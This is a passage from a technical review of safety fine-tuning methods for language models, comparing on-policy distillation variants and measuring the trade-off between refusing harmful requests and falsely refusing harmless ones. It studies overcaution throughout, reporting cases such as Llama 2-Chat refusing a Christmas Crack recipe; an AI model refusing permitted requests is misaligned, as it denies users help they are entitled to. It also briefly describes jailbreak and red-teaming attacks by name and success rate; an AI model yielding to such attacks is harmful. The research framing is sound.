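$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\log \frac{p_0(y \mid c, x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right] - D_{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0)$$

The first term rewards answers that the prompt makes more likely, and the second is the usual KL penalty with a weight of 1. The teacher gives a target at every token, so the student gets more information from each answer than it would from a reward model, which gives one score at the end.

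Running the teacher over a finished answer takes much less compute than generating one, but the student has to write new answers throughout training. The developer also needs the teacher's token probabilities, and can't read and filter the answers before training starts, as the ordinary method allows.

### What the direction of the divergence changes

The loss above uses the reverse KL divergence (the "backward divergence" in the earlier account of BOND), which puts the student first. Ordinary context distillation uses the forward divergence, which puts the teacher first. Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the direction matters only when the match is inexact.

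Suppose the teacher refuses a dangerous request curtly 90% of the time and with an explanation 10% of the time. Two imperfect students compare as follows.

| Student's probabilities (curt, explained) | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.30 | 0.116 | 0.154 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.144 | 0.071 |

The forward divergence is lower for the student that explains too often, while the reverse divergence is lower for the student that has almost stopped explaining. The reverse divergence weights each answer by how often the student gives it, so it barely penalises the student for making an answer too rare. Reverse KL therefore tends to concentrate a student on the teacher's most common answers, which is useful if the teacher's rare answers are unsafe but harmful if they are the informative ones.

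A developer can choose the direction of the KL divergence separately from which model writes the training text. The four teams described below all trained on text from the student, but two used reverse KL, one used forward KL, and one used an equal mixture of both.

### Microsoft's test with medical and safety prompts

The most direct comparison with ordinary context distillation is in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, by Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026). They distilled two system prompts that an earlier project had optimised automatically. The medical prompt asks for accurate, reasoned answers to multiple-choice questions. The safety prompt asks the model to judge whether a statement is offensive or hateful and explain why.

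They trained each student for 50 steps of 128 requests, with a frozen teacher of the same size, and tested it on 500 held-out questions per task. They call their method OPCD. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Ordinary distillation | OPCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
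| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

OPCD did better in five of the six comparisons, and that consistency is more persuasive than any single difference. With 500 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so only the gains on the medical task with the two weaker models are large compared with the error.

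Both forms of distillation also beat the prompted model, though a student that only imitates that model should at best match it. Part of the reason may be that the team saved the model every two steps and averaged the results of the three checkpoints with the best test accuracy, which raises the reported accuracy of every trained model. Some of the improvement may also come from better formatting. Llama-3.2-3B scored 30.7% on yes-or-no questions without the prompt, worse than guessing, so it probably often failed to give its answer in the required form.

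Ye and colleagues measured side effects with IF-Eval, a test of following precise instructions. They report these results for a different set of runs, in which the context was a list of lessons a model had drawn from earlier maths problems or simple grid games.

| Task and model | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, OPCD | IF-Eval before training | IF-Eval, ordinary | IF-Eval, OPCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
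| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 79.5 | 80.9 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 35.2 | 38.3 | 67.3 | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 51.6 | 53.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 | 82.4 |

OPCD lost slightly less in each case, but the differences on maths and Sokoban are too small to mean much. The gap was clearer on Frozen Lake, where Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with three randomly chosen sets of lessons. IF-Eval was 65.1% after ordinary distillation and 67.1% after OPCD. For the safety prompt, they tested forgetting with the medical questions instead. A 3B student trained by OPCD kept roughly its original accuracy and scored about 4 points higher than one trained by ordinary distillation.

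These results depended on keeping the teacher frozen. With a frozen teacher, accuracy was 53.9% on Sokoban and 56.8% on the medical questions. When the team updated the teacher along with the student, accuracy was 18.8% and 50.0%. Updating the teacher changes the target during training, and the student's errors become part of that target.

OPCD changed both the source of the text and the direction of the divergence, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

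### OPSA and the safety tax

Safety training often lowers a model's scores on mathematics, science and programming, a loss known as the safety tax. One explanation is that the training answers come from people or other models and don't resemble what the model would write. ThinkSafe, a method from early 2026, tries to avoid this by instructing the model to refuse, filtering the answers it writes with a safety classifier, and fine-tuning it on those that pass. This resembles targeted context distillation, except that Meta selected answers by comparing two of them instead of applying a pass threshold.

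Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that training on a fixed set of answers still causes part of the safety tax, even if the model wrote them. On 500 harmful requests, they compared a small model's next-token probabilities with those of a copy told to refuse. The probabilities differed most over the first ten tokens, especially at openings such as "Sure" and "Here", and much less after the thirtieth. Ordinary fine-tuning trains on every token of a long answer, including hundreds that have little to do with whether to refuse.

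The OPSA method trains the student on its own answers, with an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL. For harmful requests, the frozen teacher's prompt includes an instruction to refuse, and for harmless ones, an instruction to help without disclaimers. The method therefore needs every training request to be labelled harmful or harmless, much as Meta needed to know which prompts were adversarial.

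A teacher that answers unsafely despite its instruction has little to offer the student, so Fu and colleagues introduced the teacher flip rate to choose the instruction. For $N$ harmful requests,

$$\text{flip rate}(c) = \frac{\text{requests answered unsafely without } c \text{ but safely with } c}{N}$$

If a model answers 70 of 100 requests unsafely, and an instruction makes 50 of those answers safe, the instruction's flip rate is 50% of all requests. Measuring it requires no training. The team had GPT-5.5 write 30 instructions that varied in strength, length and framing, and chose the one with the highest flip rate. That instruction permits only a brief refusal and forbids offering a safer or educational version, which is nearly the opposite of Meta's answer templates.

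To check the measure, they trained three small models with each of three instructions. The weakest instruction had flip rates of 9% to 19%, depending on the model, and the strongest had rates of 54% to 78%. In every model, instructions with higher flip rates led to fewer harmful answers after training. Three instructions is a small sample for testing a ranking, but the differences were large.

The detailed results suggest that training with stronger instructions increased over-refusal, although Fu and colleagues say there was no corresponding increase. On WildBenign, a set of harmless requests, Qwen3-0.6B falsely refused 0.3% after training with the weakest instruction and 23.5% with the strongest. The rate rose from about 0% to 19.0% on Qwen3-1.7B and from 4.1% to 16.5% on R1-Distill-1.5B, one of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on answers from R1. The flip rate doesn't measure these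 false refusals because it counts only harmful requests.

The main experiment used 40,000 requests and five models from the Qwen3 and R1-Distill families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. All results are percentages.

| Model | Safety score, ThinkSafe | Safety score, OPSA | Reasoning before training | Reasoning, ThinkSafe | Reasoning, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 82.7 | 88.2 | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
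| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.9 | 92.9 | 71.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1 | 96.4 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 69.2 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 90.8 | 93.1 | 73.0 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

Fu and colleagues highlight gains of 8.85 points on R1-Distill-1.5B and 5.49 on Qwen3-0.6B, both small models. These are differences in safety score between OPSA and ThinkSafe, not in reasoning. The score is 100% minus the average of five failure rates, three for harmful answers and two for false refusals. On R1-Distill-1.5B, harmful answers fell from 42.0% to 32.3% and false refusals from 13.9% to 6.3%. On Qwen3-0.6B, harmful answers fell from 19.0% to 15.4% and false refusals from 14.8% to 6.4%, so about 60% of that model's gain comes from refusing fewer harmless requests.

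On Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, harmful answers fell from 13.8% to 3.9%, but false refusals rose from 4.6% to 11.9%. On Qwen3-8B, OPSA gained only 0.3 points because ThinkSafe had left little room for improvement.

ThinkSafe lowered reasoning scores by an average of 3.5 points across the five models, while OPSA lowered them by 0.4. More than half of that difference comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. On Qwen3-8B, OPSA raised the HumanEval score from 82.9% before training to 93.3%, and there is no obvious reason why safety training would do this. The researchers cut off answers at 4,096 tokens, so a model that learned to reason more briefly might complete more programs without getting better at programming.

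OPSA's advantage might not come entirely from training on the student's own text. ThinkSafe trains on single sampled tokens, while OPSA uses the teacher's whole distribution, which gives a much less noisy signal. Unlike ThinkSafe, OPSA also uses an instruction to be helpful on harmless requests. Training on the teacher's answers, while keeping its full distributions and both instructions, would isolate the effect of who writes the text.

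The direction of the divergence mattered much less in this setting. On Qwen3-0.6B, forward KL gave a safety score of 88.8%, reverse KL 88.5% and the mixture 88.2%. Forward KL produced fewer harmful answers but more false refusals than the mixture. These are single runs on the smallest model, but all three scores are at least 5.5 points above ThinkSafe's 82.7% and within 0.6 points of each other.

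OPSA was most effective against attacks that supply a compliant beginning for the model to continue. On R1-Distill-1.5B, the average success rate of these attacks was 14.3% with ThinkSafe and 3.6% with OPSA. On Qwen3-1.7B, it was 3.8% with ThinkSafe and zero with OPSA. This fits the idea that training on the student's own openings helps it recover from bad ones. Against PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, OPSA did better than ThinkSafe on two models and worse on three.

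### When the teacher says too little

A teacher that refuses reliably can still give poor answers. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried the same general approach on Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that works with images and text. They gave the teacher a written set of safety principles and trained the student with reverse KL. On BeaverTails-V, which compares answers in pairs, the trained model beat the original in 64.5% of comparisons on safety but only 25% on helpfulness (equal quality would give 50%).

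The trained model's answers were shorter and more alike. When asked about training elephants for the circus, the original model described the methods and explained why critics consider them abusive. The trained model declined to describe the methods and offered to discuss elephant welfare.

Wen and colleagues found that the principles had made the teacher's answers short and cautious, and they argue that reverse KL amplified this. The two-answer example shows how that could happen. Adding forward KL wherever the teacher was uncertain raised the helpfulness win rate to 45.9%, but the safety win rate fell to 50.8%, no better than before training. In the same test, GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method used for DeepSeek-R1, reached 63.8% on safety and 50.7% on helpfulness, so safety can improve without a loss of helpfulness. Wen and colleagues fine-tune the teacher on a mixture of cautious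 and informative answers before distilling from it, and report better safety and helpfulness than the methods they compared it with.

OPSA might have a similar problem, because its chosen instruction forbids useful alternatives. Its tests on harmful requests would miss this, since they count unsafe answers but do not measure whether a refusal is informative. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) also deals with the reliability of the teacher's context. A worked solution to a maths problem can usually be treated as correct, but a description of what a user intends may be wrong, so the paper treats checking that description as a condition for using this kind of training.

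### EOPSA: training on selected tokens

Another problem is that once the student has written several hundred tokens of an unsafe answer, the teacher may continue it despite its instruction to refuse. From that point, the targets no longer teach safety. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures this with the teacher rescue rate, which is how often the answer ends up safe when the student writes the first $t$ tokens and the teacher finishes it. Early in training, the rate drops sharply as $t$ grows.

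Stopping every answer after a few tokens would avoid the unreliable targets, but they found that longer reliable beginnings led to safer models. EOPSA therefore adjusts the limit during training, trying lengths of 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens and using the longest one with a rescue rate of at least 75%. In their run, the limit began at 128 tokens and rose to 1,024 after 50 steps, by which time the student's openings had become safer.

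The team's other criticism is that adding an instruction changes the teacher's wording as well as its willingness to refuse. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the KL divergence, but 71% of those tokens had nothing to do with safety. For example, at one position the teacher preferred "handle" to the student's "approach". Learning such changes wastes training and may disturb the model's reasoning.

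EOPSA compares the student's most likely next token with the teacher's and trains only where switching from the student's token to the teacher's suggests a change towards safety. Examples are a switch from "Then" to "But", or from a word about doing the task, such as "make", to one about examining it, such as "check". Before training, a language model sorts example pairs into categories to produce word lists for each model family. At the selected positions, the student learns the teacher's whole distribution with forward KL. On Qwen3-1.7B, EOPSA trained on about 7 tokens per answer, compared with 654 for ordinary on-policy distillation. Overall, it trained on about 2% of the tokens generated.

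The results below average four tests of safety, two of false refusals and four of reasoning. All are percentages.

| Model and measure | Before training | ThinkSafe | OPSA | EOPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, safe answers | 54.4 | 79.5 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, false refusals | 0.2 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | 62.8 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, safe answers | 71.4 | 93.0 | 96.7 | 98.1 |
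| Qwen3-4B, false refusals | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 74.7 | 74.1 | 73.6 | 74.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, safe answers | 45.2 | 70.4 | 93.4 | 96.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, false refusals | 1.4 | 4.2 | 12.6 | 14.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, reasoning | 66.7 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |

These figures only partly support OPSA. It was safer than ThinkSafe on all three models, but it also refused more harmless requests on all three and scored slightly lower on reasoning on two. Fu and colleagues reported that OPSA scored 4.2 points higher than ThinkSafe on reasoning with Qwen3-1.7B, but in the EOPSA team's tests it scored 0.3 points lower. The two teams used different benchmarks, and the EOPSA team stood to benefit from a weak result for OPSA, although it ran both rival methods with their official code and settings. Both teams found that OPSA made Qwen3-1.7B safer than ThinkSafe did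 but caused more false refusals.

EOPSA reduced the reasoning loss but still produced far more false refusals than the untrained models and ThinkSafe. Its token filter contributed more than its length adjustment. On Qwen3-1.7B, removing the filter lowered the share of safe answers by 5 points, while removing the length adjustment lowered it by 2.

With a fixed limit of 128 tokens, Liu and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing 2% of the tokens. The model began at 54.4% safe answers. Random choice raised this to 80.4%, choosing the tokens with the largest KL divergence raised it to 85.3%, and using their word lists raised it to 90.0%. Training on very few tokens evidently gives much of the improvement, even when they are chosen at random, though the word lists add a further gain.

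Neither on-policy method was consistently better against automated attacks. On Qwen3-4B, an attack that searches for a string to add to a request succeeded 21% of the time before this training. The rate was 12% after ThinkSafe, 17% after EOPSA and 37% after OPSA. Each figure comes from only 100 requests, but the rate after OPSA is well above the rate before training.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share of safe answers rose above 99% for both, and reasoning scores fell by about half a point or less. They did not train ThinkSafe or OPSA at those sizes, so it is unclear whether EOPSA's advantage persists. Even 32 billion parameters may be small compared with the models that large companies deploy. The safety tests used single requests. In a long conversation, earlier unsafe answers would give the model a much longer text to continue, and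 the falling rescue rate suggests that refusing might then become harder. The re-run of OPSA by a competing team is a useful partial check, but a test by a team with no method of its own to promote would provide stronger evidence.

### Choosing tokens and choosing answers

Meta's selection rule for Llama 2 accepts or rejects whole answers, keeping the preprompted one only where the safety reward model scores it higher. If an answer contains a good refusal and a page of vague moralising, the student learns both or neither. EOPSA can train on the part where the answer starts to refuse and skip much of the surrounding wording.

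EOPSA's filter cannot check whether the teacher was right to refuse. It selects "But" and "illegal" because these words concern safety, even if the request was harmless and the student had been about to answer it well. If the teacher answered the question about the Republican elephant by turning from the history of the cartoon to a warning about stereotypes, the filter might select the tokens that make the answer worse. Meta's rule does compare the two complete answers, although its reward model was poor at choosing between two safe ones. OPSA and EOPSA rely on labels that separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so a wrong label can train behaviour the developer wants to avoid.

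A developer could combine the two kinds of selection by first comparing the student's answer with the teacher's on both safety and helpfulness scores, and skipping requests where the teacher does no better. On the remaining requests, token selection would limit what the student copies. The comparison would again require the teacher to write complete answers, which takes more compute than running it over the student's text, but it might be needed only for requests whose labels are uncertain.

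## What do the two methods cost in helpfulness?

Refusing is nearly always a safe response, even to a harmless request. A developer who picks training answers by a safety score, or samples them with a safety preprompt, can therefore produce a model that refuses too often. How much helpfulness the model loses depends on how the developer weighs safety against helpfulness, and the measured loss depends heavily on which requests the researchers test.

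### Why refusals score well for safety and badly for helpfulness

In the Llama 2 report, an explanation of a Ponzi scheme scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness, while a refusal to help cheat car buyers scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. The refusal calls the plan illegal and suggests seeking financial assistance, but gives none of the help requested. Touvron and colleagues chose these examples to show the conflict between safety and helpfulness, so they may be extreme. But when the team plotted both scores for the whole safety test set, some safe answers had low helpfulness scores and some unsafe answers had high ones.

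The refusal to the car seller is a good answer despite its low helpfulness score. A refusal to give someone a cake recipe would also be safe and score low on helpfulness, so neither the helpfulness score nor the safety score can show whether a refusal was right.

Bai and colleagues found the same conflict in Anthropic's comparisons. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at predicting which answers raters found less harmful, and those trained mainly on harmlessness data did much worse than chance on helpfulness. To score that far below chance, a reward model must have learned a preference opposed to the raters', such as a general preference for answers that comply.

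In Meta's tests, SteamSHP-XL, a publicly available reward model, agreed with Anthropic's raters on 66.8% of helpfulness comparisons but only 34.2% of harmlessness comparisons. Always choosing the answer it scored lower would have matched the raters in 65.8% of the harmlessness comparisons.

Bai and colleagues largely solved this problem by training on a mixture of both kinds of data. Larger reward models did better on both kinds of comparison and depended less on the proportions of the mixture. Chat models trained with these mixed rewards were very helpful and much less harmful than those trained for helpfulness alone. A reward model can evidently learn to score compliance higher for some requests and refusal higher for others, but the conflict remains for requests it can't reliably tell apart.

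Selecting answers by safety score can turn a slight tendency to refuse into a strong one. Suppose a model refuses some harmless request 10% of the time, and the safety score ranks every refusal above every real answer. Best-of-16 sampling returns a refusal if at least one of the 16 samples is a refusal, which happens 81% of the time. Targeted context distillation compares only two answers, but one is generated with a preprompt that makes the model more cautious. If the model refuses half the time with the preprompt, the method selects a refusal in $1 - 0.9 \times 0.5$, or 55%, of cases.

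### Best-of-16 sampling against human attackers

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers from chat models for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They tested four kinds of model, each in three sizes from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters: a plain model, one prompted with 14 sample conversations, one that used rejection sampling (best of 16), and one trained by reinforcement learning. The workers made 38,961 attempts without knowing which model they were talking to, and rated the success of each attempt from 0 to 4.

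In the best-of-16 version, the prompted model generated 16 answers, and the attacker saw the two that a reward model scored as least harmful. The researchers did not fine-tune a model on these answers.

Attackers rated themselves least successful against this version at every model size. It also did well on the lowest harmlessness score in each conversation, although the largest model trained by reinforcement learning did equally well. The attackers' ratings are better evidence, because the harmlessness scores came from the same reward model that had selected this version's answers. But the attackers' ratings are noisy. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 conversations with two of the other models, agreement among all the raters was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

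Ganguli and colleagues got the impression from reading the conversations that the best-of-16 answers tended to be harmless because they were evasive. They didn't count evasive answers or measure helpfulness. Since the workers were trying to provoke harmful answers, probably few conversations contained a legitimate request that the model could wrongly refuse. The finding is a reason to watch for evasiveness when selecting for safety, but it doesn't show how much helpfulness was lost.

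The evasiveness is a little surprising, because the researchers had also trained the reward model on helpfulness comparisons to keep models from becoming harmless just by refusing to help. One cause may be that attackers picked the more harmful answer at each turn, so their conversations tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues note that this explores bad behaviour thoroughly but is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. A reward model trained on such conversations can learn which answers to avoid while seeing few refusals that give a reason or offer an alternative. Also, if none of the 16 candidates is a thoughtful refusal, the least harmful one may be the vaguest.

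The prompted model was no harder to attack than the plain one. Askell and colleagues had earlier found that a prompt of this kind, and the model distilled from it, reduced toxic text. Ganguli and colleagues suggest the results differ because toxicity tests use fixed sentence openings, which are less adversarial than a person in conversation. If so, a student could copy its prompted teacher perfectly and still produce harmful text when a determined user attacks it, because the prompt gave the teacher little protection.

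### How Meta combined the two scores

Meta needed a single reward for each answer when it trained Llama 2-Chat with PPO. If $r_s$ and $r_h$ are the safety and helpfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule was

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag or } r_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ r_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A safety tag marks a prompt that might lead to an unsafe answer. After choosing the score, Meta used the inverse of the function $\sigma$ to convert it back to an unbounded scale, rescaled the results to a standard mean and spread, and subtracted the KL penalty.

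The tag can change which answer the rule rewards. Suppose a refusal to explain Ponzi schemes scored the same as the refusal to help the car seller.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward with a tag | Reward without a tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the scheme | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Refuses | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

PPO would train the model to refuse if the prompt is tagged and to explain the fraudulent scheme in full if it isn't. In neither case would it train the model to compromise, for example by describing the warning signs for investors without explaining how to set up the fraud. Because a tagged prompt gives no direct reward for helpfulness, wrongly tagging a harmless request encourages false refusals.

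The cut-off of 0.15 only partly protects against unsafe answers to prompts without a tag. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the cut-off were unsafe, so it produced few false alarms, but it caught only 55% of all the unsafe answers. If it caught the same share for prompts without a tag, the rule would judge nearly half of the unsafe answers to those prompts on helpfulness alone.

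The rule can also rank a less safe answer above a safer one, because it puts safety and helpfulness scores on one scale. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14. The warning about sexual activity with a pan, which scored 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness, would get only 0.07. A safe answer of even modest helpfulness would beat both. Giving every answer below the cut-off a lower reward than any answer above it would fix this.

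Touvron and colleagues state the rule only for PPO, but a developer could also use it for best-of-$n$ sampling. The conversion and rescaling would then make no difference, because neither changes the order of the answers, but the tag and the cut-off would still have an effect.

### What more safety data did to Llama 2

Meta also tested how training on more safety data affects helpfulness. The researchers fine-tuned six versions of the pretrained Llama 2 model, each for two passes through its data. Every version trained on the same helpfulness data, about 0.9 million samples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 0.1 million safety samples. Safety data therefore made up at most about a tenth of any version's training data.

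The average safety score rose substantially as the amount of safety data increased, and the very low scores gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Touvron and colleagues suggest that they already had enough helpfulness data to prevent a decline.

Some answers had nevertheless become more cautious. The team trained a classifier to detect refusals and ran it on the helpfulness test set and 210 borderline prompts.

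| Test prompts | Lowest false-refusal rate | Highest false-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary helpfulness prompts | 0.006% (1 case) | 0.05% (8 cases) |
| Borderline prompts | 15% | 27% |

If one case is 0.006% of the first set, that set contained about 16,000 answers. Eight refusals that each lost 0.9 points of helpfulness would lower the average by less than 0.001. So the average can stay flat even if the model has become noticeably worse at a few kinds of request.

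On the borderline set, refusals rose from about 32 of the 210 prompts to about 57, an increase that chance alone would not easily explain. Even the lowest rate was 15%, so the added safety data can't account for all of these refusals. The helpfulness data may also contain some refusals, or the model may not recognise certain phrases. Llama 2-Chat refused to explain how to make a "bomb drink" for a party on the grounds that bombs are dangerous and serving alcohol to minors is illegal. It also refused to give a recipe for Christmas Crack because it mistook the sweet for crack cocaine.

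How much this matters depends on how often people ask borderline questions. If 1% of requests were borderline, a rise from 15% to 27% would mean 12 more false refusals in every 10,000 requests. Most users would never notice, but a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about a murder might see them regularly.

Meta's sample answers show how the change can happen for a single request. The table covers a request for "hilariously spicy" comedy roast jokes and the earlier role-play about pizza. The scores are for one answer from each version of the model.

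| Safety data used | Roast, safety | Roast, helpfulness | Pizza, safety | Pizza, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | not given | not given | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

When asked for a roast, the model trained with 25% of the safety data declined to write offensive jokes but offered some milder ones. With 50% or more, it offered only general advice on humour. Going from 25% to 100% raised the answer's safety score by 0.02 and lowered its helpfulness score by 0.10. On the pizza request, the model went along with the request until the last step, then objected to the word "abomination", which the user had included in the character's opinions. Helpfulness did not fall steadily as safety rose on either request, and the same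 increase in safety data can barely affect the helpfulness of one answer but ruin another.

Meta's own reward models scored all these answers, so the scores might not reflect losses that people would notice. The helpfulness model gave the pizza refusal a very low score, which suggests that it can at least detect an obvious false refusal. It may be worse at detecting answers that have become slightly vaguer, and the refusal classifier wouldn't count those either.

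The experiment varied all the safety data together, so it can't show how much of the rise in false refusals came from context distillation, rejection sampling or human-written examples. It also doesn't show how the balance would change under PPO, because Touvron and colleagues used the supervised fine-tuning recipe, even though they presented the experiment as part of the RLHF stage.

A separate comparison, closer to Meta's actual pipeline, used two intermediate versions of Llama 2-Chat, one trained with adversarial prompts in the RLHF stage and one without. The version trained with these prompts scored higher on the safety test set, and its helpfulness scores on ordinary prompts showed no clear decline. This supports the claim that safety training does little harm to helpfulness on ordinary requests, but the reward models again did the scoring, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects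 of the two methods.

The human safety evaluation gives some independent evidence of how helpful the safe answers were. Raters used a five-point scale on which 1 and 2 meant a safety violation, 3 meant safe but unhelpful, and 5 meant safe and very helpful. Falcon, a rival open model, had a similar violation rate to the 34B version of Llama 2-Chat but a lower average rating, 3.88 against 4.45. Falcon often avoided violations by answering in a sentence or two. Llama 2-Chat's safe answers to adversarial prompts were therefore usually more than bare refusals, at least by Meta's guidelines, which may favour its own model.

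Even Meta's human test of helpfulness can't isolate how much caution reduces helpfulness. Meta asked raters which answer was better, meaning "helpful while also being safe and honest", so they might have favored some answers for being cautious. Touvron and colleagues concede that their safety tuning sometimes "goes too far", and that users may see the model decline certain requests or add too many safety details.

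### Harder tests of false refusal

Later researchers built much larger sets of borderline prompts. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared its own set with four earlier ones by running the same models on all five.

| Test set | Number of prompts | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 12.1% |
| OKTest | 350 | 19.8% |
| PHTest | 3,260 | 14.0% |
| OR-Bench | about 80,000 | 6.2% |
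| FalseReject | about 16,000 | 40.5% |

People wrote the XSTest and OKTest prompts, while language models generated the prompts in the other sets. To make FalseReject, one model wrote requests meant to look harmful but be harmless, and another judged whether they were harmless. The first model used this feedback to make its requests look more harmful while keeping them harmless. The researchers kept a request only if at least one model in a test group refused it and a final check confirmed it was harmless. Human annotators then reviewed the 1,100 prompts in the test set.

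The 40.5% refusal rate is high because the test was built from prompts that some model had already refused. The rate is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how often models wrongly refuse ordinary users' requests. A developer could get a refusal rate of 6% or 40% from the same models, depending on the test.

Zhang and colleagues tested 29 models on FalseReject. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both complied with fewer than half of the harmless requests. DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5%, but two other reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, complied much less often, so reasoning at length before answering evidently doesn't prevent false refusals by itself. These were leading models in early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. In the 2026 experiments with OPSA and EOPSA, safety training still made several small models refuse more harmless requests.

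A simple count of refusals treats a partial answer as either a success or a failure. Zhang and colleagues therefore sort answers into direct refusals, full compliance, and safe partial compliance, in which the model helps but leaves out anything harmful. Their "useful safety rate" is

$$\text{for harmless prompts:}\quad \frac{\text{full compliance} + \text{safe partial compliance}}{\text{all harmless prompts}}$$

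$$\text{for harmful prompts:}\quad \frac{\text{direct refusals} + \text{safe partial compliance}}{\text{all harmful prompts}}$$

DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.7% on harmless prompts by this measure, compared with 87.5% by the simple count. The difference of about 12 points is presumably partial answers, so the model almost never refused outright. However, both of the measure's formulas count safe partial compliance as a success, so a model that answered every request only partially, even harmless ones, would score 100% on both.

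The high compliance rate also doesn't make DeepSeek-R1 the best-balanced model. A model can avoid false refusals by refusing very little, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found safety problems in reasoning models, including R1. A fair comparison needs harmful and harmless prompts about the same subjects.

FalseReject also includes about 15,000 training prompts with answers, which the researchers produced using something close to Meta's answer templates. They gave a language model each prompt, the name and definition of its risk category, and a format to follow. The answer first distinguishes the safe and unsafe readings of the request. It then responds to the safe reading in detail, explains what would be risky about the other, and ends by stressing caution. Training another model on the prompts and answers alone follows the same principle as context distillation.

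Meta's template for criminal content instructs the model to refuse and then offer alternatives, while this one instructs it to answer whatever it safely can. Zhang and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the data substantially reduced false refusals without compromising overall safety or general language ability. How much helpfulness is lost therefore depends partly on the added instructions. The format might still make some answers tiresome, since a user who asks for a "bomb drink" would get the recipe but perhaps also a paragraph about explosives.

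### When training on refusals makes a model less safe

Developers may accept some false refusals in exchange for a safer model, but training on refusals doesn't always make one safer. In the experiment with o1-mini's refusals, *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* fine-tuned three small models, then tested them on 3,150 new prompts in ten languages, six of them absent from the training data.

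The researchers used a language model to class 57.2% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without becoming unsafe. They then repeated the training with only the simple refusals. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on the test set and accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

| Model and measure | Before training | All answers | Simple refusals only |
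|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unsafe answers | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, unsafe answers | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, unsafe answers | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, mathematics | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

Training on all the answers raised the rate of unsafe answers by up to 16.6 points, although o1-mini answered unsafely only 3.1% of the time. Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen. The increase for Llama could have been due to chance, though Llama also gave more irrelevant or nonsensical answers. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, got worse by 0.9 to 8.4 points, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

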